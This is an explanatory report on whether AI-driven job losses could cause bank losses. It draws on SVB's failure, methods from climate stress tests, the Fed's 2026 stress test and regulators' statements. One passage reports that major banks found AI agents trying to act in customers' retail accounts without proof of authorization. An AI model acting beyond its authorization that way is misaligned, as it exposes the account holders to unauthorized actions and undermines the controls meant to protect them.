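Banks would probably recognize losses late in this case too. They carry most loans at cost, minus an allowance for expected defaults, so a loan to a software company can lose much of its market value while the borrower is still paying. SVB's losses were in its published accounts, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been increasing their bets against it since April 2022. Yet on March 1, 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts covering the bank still rated its shares "buy" or "hold". Depositors ran only when the bank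 sold bonds and sought capital. If a bank had to sell software loans at 70 cents on the dollar, depositors elsewhere might start asking about their own banks' loans.

The Fed's 2022 stress test didn't cover the danger of rising interest rates. It combined a severe recession with very low rates, which would have made SVB's bonds more valuable. SVB wasn't due to take its first official test until 2024 anyway. Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Senate that the Fed's November 2022 stability report had not highlighted any of the problems that brought down the three banks. He also called the examiners' failure to appreciate SVB's bond losses "shocking" (Kupiec 2023). Fed staff had discussed rising rates and unrealized losses in September and October 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

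A better scenario might not have been enough. First Republic's model showed the problem, and its board did nothing. SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests in 2022, and its managers responded partly by loosening the assumptions. Both banks had enough warning to raise capital or move into shorter-term investments before March, although an FDIC official made a fair point that banks had not been modeling a rise in rates of five percentage points in so short a time.

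### Why loan losses would be harder to fix

The 2023 losses came mostly from safe assets that fell in value as interest rates rose. A Treasury bond that has fallen to $80 still pays $100 at maturity, so the Fed could lend $100 against it and expect full repayment. A $100 loan to an outsourcing company that has lost its clients might never pay back more than $40. If the Fed lent $100 against that loan, it could lose $60. A guarantee of all deposits could still stop a run in a displacement shock, but somebody would have to cover the losses on the bad loans.

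Loan losses would at least build up slowly, giving a bank time to raise capital or cut its dividend. The failed banks also had unusually high shares of uninsured deposits. At other large regional banks the share was 41%, less than half of SVB's. A more typical bank with the same loan losses would be much less likely to suffer a run.

### Which way would interest rates go?

Banks could survive a displacement shock far more easily if interest rates fell. Suppose a bank has $90 million of capital and $500 million of fixed-rate bonds and mortgages with a duration of five years, and the shock causes $40 million of loan losses. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

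| | Rates fall by 2 points | Rates don't change | Rates rise by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital before the shock | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Loan losses | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Change in value of fixed-rate assets | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Capital at market values | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The same loan losses leave the bank stronger than before if rates fall and with nothing if rates rise. The real difference would probably be smaller. When rates fall, the bank gains less on its mortgages because homeowners refinance, and its cheap deposits become less valuable. When rates rise, those deposits become more valuable, but this helps only if depositors do not run.

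In a second paper, *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (2023), Jiang and colleagues estimated that if 10% of commercial property loans defaulted, banks would lose about $80 billion more. These losses would not have caused any bank to fail in early 2022, when interest rates were low, but after rates rose they would have put dozens of mostly smaller banks at risk of a run.

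AI could push rates either way. Long-term yields fall in Citrini's scenario, as they usually do in a slump. But people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies with profitable projects want to borrow more. In the standard model:

Real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1.5 and expected growth rises from 2% to 4% a year, the real rate rises by three percentage points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024) use this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* to argue that real rates would rise if markets expected AI to transform the economy.

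The reasoning is weaker for a displacement shock, because the model treats the country as one household. If most of the gains went to owners who save much of their income, there would be more money to lend, and rates could fall even while output grew quickly.

The limited direct evidence points toward lower rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the simplest model, this means investors lowered their expectations for consumption growth or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. But the study covers few releases, all before AI companies began borrowing on the present scale.

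A slump deep enough to threaten many banks would probably bring long-term yields down eventually. The bigger danger is that yields could stay high for the first year or two of job losses, because AI companies would still be borrowing to build data centers and the government would be borrowing to support the unemployed. The Fed could cut its short-term rate, but the value of a bank's long-term bonds depends mainly on long-term yields, which the Fed has less control over.

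### Lending after March 2023

After SVB collapsed, a number of banks had to replace lost deposits with more expensive borrowing (Achugamonu, Schmidt-Eisenlohr and Seay, 2026, *Assessing Bank Resilience to a Funding Shock*). A bank that replaces $1 billion of deposits costing 1% with borrowing at 5% earns $40 million less a year, so it rebuilds its capital more slowly.

But lending did not suddenly collapse. In the Fed's survey of loan officers, the share of banks tightening standards on loans to large and mid-sized companies, minus the share easing them, was about 45% in January 2023, 46% in April and 51% in July. Most of the tightening had therefore started before the failures, when banks were already dealing with higher rates and worrying about a recession.

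Bond losses seem to have reduced lending. *Monetary Transmission Through Bank Securities Portfolios* (Greenwald, Krainer and Paul, 2024) used confidential supervisory data from 2022 and 2023 and found that banks with larger losses on their securities lent less to companies. The effect was stronger at banks that had to count paper losses in their regulatory capital. Applying that requirement to SVB would have exposed its weakness sooner, but the requirement also makes banks cut lending sooner when rates rise.

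Lending has since recovered. Bank loans grew by 1.8% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to the FDIC.

### Where banks stand in late 2026

Banks' paper losses on securities are growing again. They were $684 billion in the third quarter of 2023. The FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile* shows that they had fallen to $306 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a December report by EconoTimes (2026). These figures exclude losses on fixed-rate mortgages like First Republic's.

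Losses most recently grew by about $159 billion, as the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44% to 5.29% in three months. This suggests that each further percentage-point rise in the yield would cost banks roughly $190 billion, and that a one-point fall would return a similar amount. At regional banks, the paper losses that accounting rules deduct from shareholders' equity grew by $18 billion in the quarter and reached 15% of CET1 capital (Walker (2026), in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3*). A displacement shock now would therefore hit banks that had already lost some of their cushion.

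Banks still rely heavily on uninsured deposits. These made up 43.2% of deposits in early 2026, up from 41% at the end of March 2023, according to IntraFi's *Research Brief*. IntraFi sells a service that spreads large deposits across many banks so that insurance covers them, but it takes these figures from the FDIC.

Other measures have improved. Long-term loans and securities fell from 39.7% of bank assets in late 2022 to 33.7% at the end of 2025, although the share at small community banks was still 42.9%. The Fed rated funding risk as moderate in its November 2026 stability report, and 樊 reports that the Fed also found bank capital near record highs. Respondents to the Fed's survey for the report mentioned AI and higher long-term rates as risks much more often than in the spring.

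Supervisors could not identify another SVB from these totals, because banks report how much of their deposits is uninsured, but the standard public reports don't show which industries the depositors are in. To find a bank whose depositors and borrowers would both suffer if AI replaced the same kind of work, supervisors would have to compare the bank's list of largest depositors with its loan files.

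## What climate stress tests show about modeling stranded assets

Supervisors usually test banks against a recession, using what happened to loans in earlier recessions. That approach doesn't work well when a new technology or law makes some borrowers' assets nearly worthless while the rest of the economy grows. Central banks have already faced this problem with climate change, and have tried to estimate what lenders would lose if new laws or technologies suddenly made coal, oil and gas much less valuable. They call this transition risk, to distinguish it from the physical risk of floods, storms and heat.

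Most climate stress tests were exploratory, meaning that supervisors used them to look for weaknesses without setting any bank's required capital. The loss figures don't apply to AI, but much of the method does, and supervisors could easily repeat some of the mistakes.

### From a new technology to a lender's losses

Climate stress testing has four steps, though many tests omit the last. Researchers choose a scenario, such as a sudden carbon tax or a breakthrough in batteries, and use an economic model to estimate its effect on output, interest rates and share prices. They then divide the damage among industries according to how much each depends on fossil fuels. Next, they look up how much each bank, insurer or pension fund has lent to or invested in each industry. Finally, they add second-round losses, which occur when weakened lenders sell assets, cut credit or fail to repay each other.

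Stakes in fossil fuel companies make up only about 1.3% of European banks' assets, but climate policy also affects companies that burn fuel or sell to those that do, which makes the second step harder than it sounds. *A climate stress-test of the financial system* (Battiston, Mandel and colleagues, 2017) therefore sorts companies into five groups: fossil fuels, utilities, transport, energy-intensive industry and housing. Fossil fuel companies accounted for 4–13% of the shares held by each type of investor, and the five groups together accounted for 45–48%.

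Battiston and colleagues then imagined a "brown" bank that kept its fossil fuel shares and whose only utility shares were in companies that burn fossil fuels. Its value at risk, the loss it would exceed only one time in twenty, was still below 1%, mainly because banks own few shares compared with their capital. They mostly make loans, and the researchers had no loan data for individual banks. Banks' total loans to transport and energy-intensive companies equaled 44% of their capital, and their housing loans equaled 281%.

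The second round can be larger than the first. In *Climate Stress-test of the Financial System*, a set of slides on an early version of the work, Battiston assumed that all shares in fossil fuel companies became worthless. The 50 largest listed EU banks lost 2.55% of their equity directly, and 6.08% once the calculation included their claims on other financial firms. When utilities and energy-intensive companies failed too, the figures were 13.18% and 27.91%. A simplified formula shows where the increase comes from:

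Total loss of equity = first-round loss × (1 + interbank leverage × (1 − recovery rate))

Interbank leverage is a bank's lending to other banks divided by its equity. If lending and equity are equal and nothing can be recovered from a troubled bank's assets, the loss doubles. If everything can be recovered, there is no second round of losses. Older models assumed full recovery and that a claim on a bank keeps its value until that bank defaults, so they were bound to find almost no contagion. Assuming zero recovery is equally extreme, and actual recovery is probably somewhere in between.

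### The Dutch technology shock

The climate exercise closest to an AI shock comes from the Dutch central bank. *An energy transition risk stress test for the financial system* (Vermeulen, Schets and colleagues, 2018) tested €2.26 trillion of assets held by Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds. It used four five-year scenarios. In the first, governments abruptly raise the price of carbon emissions by $100 a ton. In the second, a technological breakthrough doubles the share of renewable energy. The third combines the two. In the fourth, neither happens and confidence collapses.

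The technology shock resembles AI because it needs no government decision. Cheap clean energy makes old equipment obsolete before it wears out. To decide how much, the researchers noted that mining, utilities and oil refining own about 15% of US capital goods. They assumed that 40% of this equipment would become worthless, along with 5% of everybody else's:

(15% × 40%) + (85% × 5%) ≈ 10% of all capital goods

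They then gave each of 56 industries a vulnerability factor based on the carbon dioxide emitted in making its products, including its suppliers' emissions, and scaled the factors to average 1 across the whole economy. For this scenario, they also shifted the emissions from generating other industries' power onto mining, refining and utilities, which would lose business to renewables. Each industry's share prices fall by its factor multiplied by the 2.8% fall in the whole market.

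| Industry | Vulnerability factor | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 13.5 | 38% |
| Utilities | 12.4 | 35% |
| Oil refining | 7.0 | 20% |
| Basic metals | 2.6 | 7% |
| Construction | 1.6 | 4% |
| Wholesale trade | 0.3 | 1% |

This shortcut gives impossible results when shocks are large. In the combined scenario, the market falls by 8%, which implies a 108% fall in mining shares, but the study reports a fall of 100%.

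Banks lost about 1% of the tested assets in the technology shock, and their CET1 ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points. In the combined scenario they lost 3%, and the ratio fell by 4.3 points. VBDO (2018), a Dutch association for sustainable investment, cited a newspaper's figure of €159 billion for the combined losses of all three kinds of institution. Klaas Knot, then the central bank's president, thought the combined scenario was the most likely of the four, although the study describes all of them as improbable. In *The Heat is on*, a later working paper on the same method, the largest fall in portfolio values was 11%.

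Only about 30% of the banks' losses in the combined scenario came from carbon-intensive industries. Rising interest rates caused around 40%, and the rest came from companies that emit little but suffered from the weaker economy. A supervisor who looked only at carbon-intensive borrowers would have missed most of the losses. Later work on pension funds suggests a similar pattern. In *The sensitivity of pension funds to carbon transition risk*, Dillema, Kolman and van Dijk (2024) estimated that a carbon tax of €200 a ton would cut the value of Dutch funds' shareholdings by 5.7%, and a €400 tax by 9.1%, though only about 9% of those holdings were in the three most carbon-intensive sectors.

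Vermeulen and colleagues left out mortgages, commercial property and fire sales. They also relied on a model of the world economy in which past relationships continue to hold, but a technological revolution could change those relationships.

### Britain, the euro area and the United States

In three larger exercises that followed, the banks made the estimates themselves, using scenarios the central bank set. The results are in the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) and the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024).

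| | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that estimated losses | 7, plus insurers | 41 | 6 |
| Length of the main transition scenario | 30 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Main result | About £110 billion of extra bank losses if governments act late | About €70 billion of losses, including floods and drought | Default probability 0.3 points higher for companies and 1 point higher for commercial property |
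| Direct effect on required capital | None | None | None |

In the British late-action scenario, governments wait ten years and then raise carbon prices steeply. Unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices fall, and banks' loss rates more than double, with many of the losses on mortgages. Across the scenarios, climate risks reduced the annual profits of banks and insurers by about 10–15% on average. The Bank of England thought they could bear this without much effect on their capital.

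The estimates varied so much that the totals deserve little trust. When British banks and insurers assessed the same corporate customers, the most pessimistic loss estimates were about ten times the most optimistic. In the American pilot, banks differed by more than one percentage point on over 20% of loans to borrowers they shared, and by more than five points on almost 6%. These differences are large compared with the average effect on company loans, which was 0.3 points.

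Averages also obscured how much worse some borrowers fared. The default probability rose by more than five percentage points for nearly 2% of the American company loans. In a British scenario with no new climate policy, a tenth of the postcode areas the Bank analyzed accounted for 45% of mortgage losses.

### Why the projected losses were modest

The tests' long horizons made losses much easier for banks to absorb. Suppose a bank has $80 million of capital, earns $10 million a year before loan losses, and will lose $60 million on stranded borrowers. If the losses are spread evenly over 30 years, they come to $2 million a year and the bank stays profitable throughout. If they are spread over three years, they come to $20 million a year and the bank's capital falls to $50 million. Losses were somewhat concentrated in the British scenario. About 40% of the extra losses from acting late came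 in the first five years of the transition, or roughly £9 billion a year, compared with an average of less than £4 billion a year over the whole 30 years.

The scenarios were also fairly mild. In the ECB's three-year scenario, the EU economy still grows by 7.4%, compared with 10.5% without the shock. The ordinary stress test of 2021, which included a severe downturn, produced almost €400 billion of losses at 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. That is about €8 billion per bank, compared with €1.7 billion in the climate test. The climate test also covered only about a third of the banks' exposures, but even tripling its result to €210 billion would give only about half the losses of the ordinary test. Tripling is a crude correction, since the missing loans may be safer.

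Assuming that banks keep the same loans can make a stress test overstate or understate losses. The Bank of England assumed that banks would keep their 2020 loans for 30 years, but said this probably exaggerates losses because real banks would stop lending to failing industries. For its long scenarios, the ECB let banks change their lending. In a scenario without new climate policies, banks planned to hold half as many loans to electricity and energy suppliers as in an orderly transition, which reduced their projected losses. One bank can leave an industry this way, but if all banks try, the borrowers can't refinance and default sooner. The ECB's figures leave out this effect. The Bank of England warned that such withdrawals could harm the wider economy.

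Coarse data concealed some of the risk. The ECB asked for results on 22 carbon-intensive industries, which together produced 54% of the EU's output and included retail, construction and real estate. Many banks' models also barely distinguished between industries. Projected default rates hardly differed except in mining, even though the scenarios assumed that industries would fare very differently. About a tenth of the banks considered no climate factors at all. Most of the American banks fed new numbers into existing credit models, assuming that old relationships would still hold.

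Most of the exercises also left out second-round losses, which more than doubled the first round in Battiston's slides.

The losses may also have been modest because the risk to banks is modest. Battiston and colleagues concluded that banks needn't worry about stranded fossil fuel assets themselves, since they own so few of them, and should worry more about housing and their claims on each other. The exercises can't settle this. Most of their known gaps suggest that losses would be higher, but nobody has shown that filling those gaps would produce losses large enough to cause a banking crisis rather than just reduce profits.

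### The critics, and a measure based on share prices

Viral Acharya of New York University and six colleagues reviewed these exercises in *Climate Stress Testing* (2023). They argued that scenarios should let climate policy respond to events, since a government facing a slump might delay its carbon tax. They also wanted models to include feedback between the climate and the economy. Their third criticism, probably the most important for banks, was that supervisors had mostly tested climate shocks alone, when the real danger is a climate shock that coincides with a recession or a fall in house prices.

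Three of these economists, Hyeyoon Jung, Robert Engle and Richard Berner, had already developed an alternative called CRISK, which doesn't depend on banks' own models. It measures how much capital a bank would lack after a climate shock. They track how strongly a bank's share price moves with a portfolio of coal and oil shares, a sensitivity they call the climate beta. They then ask what would happen if that portfolio lost half its value within six months:

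Equity after the shock = equity now × 0.5^(climate beta)

CRISK = 8% × debt − 92% × equity after the shock

Suppose a bank has $920 million of debt, including deposits, and shares worth $80 million. The shares are exactly 8% of the total, so the bank has no shortfall. If its climate beta is 0.3, the shock reduces the value of its shares by 19%, to $65 million. CRISK is then $73.6 million − $59.8 million, or about $14 million.

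Anyone can update CRISK daily from public data, and a bank can't improve its score by loosening an assumption. But the score is only as reliable as investors' judgment, and analysts were still recommending Silicon Valley Bank's shares days before it failed. Share prices also react to many things at once. CRISK rose sharply at large US banks in 2020, when energy prices collapsed, but the pandemic was also hurting banks in other ways.

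Supervisors had conceded several of these points before the review appeared. The ECB wrote that its €70 billion estimate "significantly understates the actual risk", and the first reason it gave was that the scenarios did not include an economic downturn. It defended the exercise as a way for banks and supervisors to learn. The Bank of England said much the same, and added that capital requirements are a poor tool for reducing emissions, though the results of its exercise might inform later work on capital. European authorities then addressed the complaint about combined shocks in a joint exercise on the EU's "Fit for 55" climate package, published in November 2024. They found that the transition alone was unlikely to threaten financial stability, but that losses were much larger when it coincided with a broader economic shock.

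These defenses are reasonable for a first attempt, but they do less to justify the loss figures, which newspapers and politicians naturally read as measures of danger.

### Retreat and revision since 2025

The Federal Reserve left the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), the group of central banks whose scenarios it had used, in January 2025, saying the group's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal responsibilities. That October, the Fed and the other main US bank regulators withdrew their climate risk principles for large banks, arguing that general risk management rules were enough. These decisions were largely about what a bank supervisor should do and didn't rest on new evidence about losses.

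In May 2025, the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which cover five years and partly address the complaint about long horizons. In December 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority tightened its expectations for how banks and insurers manage climate risk. The ECB chose geopolitical risk rather than climate for its 2026 thematic stress test.

The NGFS had based its scenarios' newest estimates of physical damage on a 2024 paper in *Nature*, which projected that climate change would lower world income by about 19% within 26 years. Critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had a large effect on the result, and the paper was retracted in December 2025. Central banks had to reconsider figures that lenders were already using. An AI scenario could depend just as heavily on a single estimate of how many jobs AI will replace, and economists disagree about that at least as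 much as they do about climate damage.

### Replacing carbon with AI exposure

The Dutch method can be rebuilt for a displacement shock, but each step needs a different measure of damage. The Dutch researchers began with equipment that becomes worthless. Here the equivalent is lost pay. Suppose that people in highly exposed jobs earn 25% of all labor income and lose a fifth of it, and that everyone else loses 2%. The figures are invented, but the calculation has the same form as the Dutch one:

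(25% × 20%) + (75% × 2%) = 6.5% of labor income

For the second step, a researcher could replace embodied emissions with embodied labor, meaning the wages that an industry and its suppliers pay for the exposed tasks that go into its products. An insurer that has outsourced its call center would still count as exposed. The researcher could calculate this from economists' existing scores of occupations' AI exposure and official statistics on who works in each industry and what industries buy from each other.

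The resulting number would be much harder to interpret than a carbon factor. A higher carbon price hurts nearly every heavy emitter, but automation may make a company with many exposed tasks more profitable. The table shows three invented companies with the same exposure and $100 of sales each. In each one, AI takes over half of the exposed work and other costs don't change.

| | Accounting firm | Software company | Outsourcing company |
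|---|---|---|---|
| Wages for exposed tasks | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Wages saved | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Sales lost to AI or to lower prices | $5 | $15 | $30 |
| Change in profit | +$10 | $0 | −$15 |
| Pay lost by employees | $15 | $15 | $15 |

An exposure score captures only the first row. To estimate company losses, researchers would also have to predict how much business each company loses, which depends on competition and on what its customers can do for themselves. Two companies in the same industry could easily have opposite outcomes, so dividing the economy into 56 industries, or even 500, wouldn't be detailed enough. The Bank of England had banks study their largest corporate customers one by one and ask about their plans for the climate transition. Similar conversations about AI would also help a bank judge the risk of its mortgages to those companies' employees.

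The last row is the same for all three companies, and it is the only one the Dutch method does not account for. The researchers estimated company defaults from GDP and share prices. In their technology shock, output was 1% below its normal path in the third year but 2% above it by the fifth, because energy had become cheaper. AI could raise output and share prices in a similar way while many households lose income. A model built on those two variables would then predict fewer defaults, which might be right for company loans but badly wrong for mortgages.

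Mapping losses to lenders would therefore have to start with the mortgages that Vermeulen and colleagues left out. It would need data on each borrower's occupation, where they live, and whether their partner does similar work. Averages would not be enough, because a bank with $320 million of home loans might have lent a quarter of that to people in exposed jobs in cities that depend on such jobs.

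| | Exposed borrowers | Other borrowers | Average for all loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | $80 million | $240 million | $320 million |
| Probability of default | 8% | 1% | 2.75% |
| Loss given default | 35% | 10% | 16.25% |
| Expected loss | $2.24 million | $0.24 million | $1.43 million |

The two groups' expected losses add up to $2.48 million, over 70% more than the bank would estimate from its averages. The total is higher because the borrowers most likely to default also have the houses most likely to lose value.

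A share-price measure like CRISK would have the same blind spot. A researcher could build an "AI beta" from the shares of software companies that AI threatens, much as Kerbl used Nvidia's. But a claims handler's future salary isn't traded, so the measure would reflect the danger to mortgages only if bank investors had already thought of it.

Other parts of the climate exercises carry over more easily. Several scenarios are better than one, particularly because an AI displacement shock and an AI investment bust would hurt different borrowers. Supervisors can also measure how much a protection matters by running the test with and without it. In the American pilot, banks estimated the damage from storms and other disasters both with and without their customers' insurance, and an AI test could make the same comparison for unemployment benefits. The decision to avoid an automatic capital charge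 makes even more sense for AI. If banks' estimates for the same borrower differ by a factor of ten, a charge based on them would mostly penalize the banks with the most pessimistic estimates.

Lenders' reactions also need monitoring. British banks said they would lend less against houses in areas at risk of flooding, which would make it harder for owners there to refinance. Similarly, a bank that knew which occupations had the highest AI exposure scores might turn down accountants and programmers whose jobs were safe. Their houses would then be harder to sell, so the test would have helped cause the losses it was meant to measure.

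An AI shock might also unfold over a few years, whereas most climate scenarios run for decades. Banks would then have less time to let risky loans mature or to cover losses from profits. The shorter period makes the modeling easier, since the ECB found that banks modeled its three-year scenario much better than its 30-year ones. But the banks used models fitted to ordinary downturns, which an AI shock may not resemble.

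## Whether regulators should run AI scenario stress tests

Every year, the Federal Reserve tests large US banks against a hypothetical recession. Unemployment reaches 10% in the 2026 version, close to the 10.2% in Citrini's memo. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that large banks could get through such a recession and keep lending. Supporters of a separate AI test therefore need to show that it would find something the existing test misses.

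### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

In the scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk and share prices fall by 58% within nine months. Households spend less, companies cut jobs and investment, and unemployment rises from 4.5%, peaking in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and output by 4.6%. Interest rates also fall, and the ten-year Treasury yield drops to 2.3%.

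The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) reports projected losses of about $708 billion over nine quarters for the 32 banks tested, including $625 billion on loans.

| Type of loan | Projected losses | Share of loans lost |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | $22.5 billion | 1.5% |
| Home equity loans | $5.5 billion | 3.2% |
| Business loans | $158.2 billion | 9.0% |
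| Commercial property | $76.5 billion | 8.8% |
| Credit cards | $203.0 billion | 17.1% |
| Car, student and other consumer loans | $54.1 billion | 7.3% |
| Other loans | $105.0 billion | 3.8% |

The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% after about a year, well above the legal minimum of 4.5%, and is back at 12.7% by the end. It recovers because the banks earn $719 billion before these losses, just enough to cover them. Even so, 17 of the 32 banks lose money over the whole period. First Citizens, which bought much of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and still lends to technology companies, has the lowest ratio, at 6.7%.

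The ratio fell less than in other recent tests, even though loan losses grew. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributes this partly to the banks' stronger interest income in 2025, which its models carry forward into the recession. The comparison with 2025 is inexact because only 22 banks took part that year. The smaller banks in the program generally take the test every other year (Federal Reserve, 2026).

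The 2026 stress test results won't change how much capital any bank must hold. In February, the Fed's board voted to leave the requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027, while it considers public comments on its models.

### How much of an AI shock this covers

The 32 banks have about $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so losses of roughly $126 billion would lower their combined ratio by one percentage point. The next table shows how far the ratio would fall if some loans did worse than the Fed projected. It ignores tax and assumes the banks take all the extra losses before the low point.

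| Change to the Fed's projection | Extra losses | Lowest CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 11.2% |
| First mortgages lose four times as much | $68 billion | 10.7% |
| Business and commercial property loans lose twice as much | $235 billion | 9.3% |
| All loans lose twice as much | $625 billion | 6.2% |

On paper, these banks as a group could survive a shock much worse than the Fed's recession, but some individual banks could not. If loan losses doubled, First Citizens would lose another 8.6% of its loans, and its capital ratio would end up far below 4.5%.

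AI might also help the banks by lowering their costs. The Fed's projection includes about $1.5 trillion of operating costs over the nine quarters. If AI cut that by a tenth, the banks would save about $155 billion, equal to a quarter of their projected loan losses. Some of the savings would come from laying off bank employees, which could add to losses on mortgages.

The Fed's scenario leaves out a lot about who would default and where. It has 28 variables, but only one national unemployment rate, one house price index and one commercial property price index, so it can't describe a slump that puts accountants in Boston out of work but not nurses in Phoenix.

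Borrowers with good credit account for little of the losses the Fed projects. First mortgages lose only 1.5% even when house prices fall by 30%, partly because the Fed considers how such loans have performed in the past. That estimate is sensible for an ordinary recession, in which most well-paid office workers keep their jobs or soon find others, but it could be much too low if their incomes fell permanently.

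A permanent loss of income would also outlast the nine-quarter test. Unemployment peaks two quarters before the test ends. The Fed continues the economic scenario for another year so that banks can set money aside for later losses, but households that had been living on savings and credit cards might default even later.

More than 4,000 US banks have less than $100 billion of assets and don't take part in the stress test. Many of them lend heavily to local landlords. The test also picks up trouble at private credit funds only through banks' loans to them.

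The hardest gap to fill concerns output and share prices. The Fed decides how far unemployment will rise, then uses an economic model to find matching paths for GDP, household income, inflation and interest rates. These variables moved together in past recessions. In a displacement shock, companies might produce more with fewer people, so GDP and share prices could rise while pay fell. The Fed's method isn't designed to produce that combination, and credit models that rely on GDP would probably understate household defaults.

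Falling interest rates also help the banks in the Fed's scenario. Banks whose capital includes paper gains and losses make about $43 billion, mostly on their bonds. They would not get that gain if borrowing for data centers kept long-term yields high.

### What authorities have said and planned

When officials discuss AI and financial stability, they usually mean AI that financial companies use, such as trading programs or credit-scoring models. A fault in these systems could cause trouble within hours, and supervisors would look for it by testing computer systems, trading limits and cash reserves. If AI reduced borrowers' incomes, the damage would take months or years to appear, and supervisors would need to test loans to find it. An authority could test trading programs thoroughly and still not know which mortgage borrowers have jobs that AI can do.

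Fed governor Michael Barr has spoken about workers and about the financial system, mostly on separate occasions. In late September, he said that AI had not yet materially affected the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare, according to Campbell's *Barr* (2026). At Yale on November 12, he urged preparation for "serious short-term disruptions" to jobs. He added that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had even created some jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Labor's share of national income had just fallen to a record low of 52.8%, from 60–65% between the Second World War and early this century.

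Four days later, in Milan, Barr turned to the financial system in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech in a year to be entirely about AI. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his concerns that trading models might all react in the same way, self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets, and attackers might use AI to break into financial systems. He also warned that AI agents acting for customers could move deposits fast enough to speed up a bank run. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorized them. Neither article mentions the debts of the workers he had discussed at Yale.

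Faster bank runs would make loan losses more dangerous. If depositors' AI agents watch for signs of strain, a bank that reports a jump in bad loans might lose deposits before its managers have explained the figures. A stress test of borrowers should therefore include an assumption about withdrawals, even if supervisors examine the agents separately.

In the Fed's latest survey of its outside contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system. Reuters reports that their worries also included cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI earnings.

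The Bank of England has come closest to planning a test of borrowers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said in March that the Bank would consider adding an AI shock to its bank stress tests. The tests would then cover a possible surge in defaults by households and companies.

By October, the plans sounded less definite. In Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), one unnamed person said turmoil caused by AI was an option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, which covers funds and insurers as well as banks. Another said the Bank had not decided, and a third said it had other options. The article describes officials' worries about trading agents, cyberattacks and overpriced shares, but not about unemployed borrowers.

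The scenario in the Bank's current system-wide exercise, on private markets, already involves AI. A shock to global supply and geopolitics causes a deep recession, AI companies lose value, and AI development slows. Because this is an AI investment bust, the results, due in 2027, will provide little evidence about displacement.

Martin Baily, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, and Lenny Mendonca, a former senior partner at McKinsey, see worker displacement as the larger danger. US mortgage debt is far larger than the debt behind data centers, which supports their view. But an investment bust could come sooner, because investors can change their minds in a week, while employers need much longer to reorganize work. Supervisors therefore have good reason to test for both displacement and a bust.

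The ECB has looked at companies more than households. Weistroffer's special feature in its November review, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), covers AI in finance and in the wider economy. According to a summary of its findings in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), banks and asset managers rely on a small group of AI and cloud providers, and could also lose money through companies whose businesses AI is changing. A new indicator suggests that a sizeable share of companies face AI-related opportunities or risks, mainly in information technology and finance.

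That indicator could help supervisors choose which borrowers to examine. But it covers opportunities as well as risks, so a high score doesn't show whether a company is more likely to default. The feature also calls for better data on how companies use AI, which supervisors would need for any test.

In their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's advisers, Cecchetti and colleagues called the labor-market changes that could weaken borrowers "highly speculative now". They also recommended phasing in regulation of AI in finance, because regulating too early can hold back innovation and regulating too late may fail to control the risks. A stress test of borrowers doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI, so starting early is less likely to hold back innovation.

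### The case for a test

A bank can examine its own loans but not those of its competitors. Suppose one bank has mortgages in a city where insurers are the main employers, another has lent to the city's office landlords, and a third has lent to a fund that finances outsourcing companies there. Each has only a tenth of its loans in the city, so each looks well diversified. If the insurers replace their staff with AI, all three banks lose money at once, and the first bank's foreclosures make the city less attractive to the landlords' tenants. A supervisor who collects loan data from all three could see the problem in advance.

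Supervisors could compare loan files without a stress test, but the standard files lack important details. A mortgage application includes the borrower's employer and job title, which lenders rarely update. A bank that also receives the borrower's salary could see a pay cut within a month. Large banks have this information for many customers, but they have little reason to connect it to their mortgage records until a supervisor asks.

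If banks collect data on borrowers' occupations, they could use it to turn down people in jobs exposed to automation, and customers may not want their lender to track their careers. Regulators could ask for totals by broad occupation and area instead of individual records, and they could bar banks from using the data in lending decisions. That ban would be hard to enforce once loan officers knew which occupations worried regulators.

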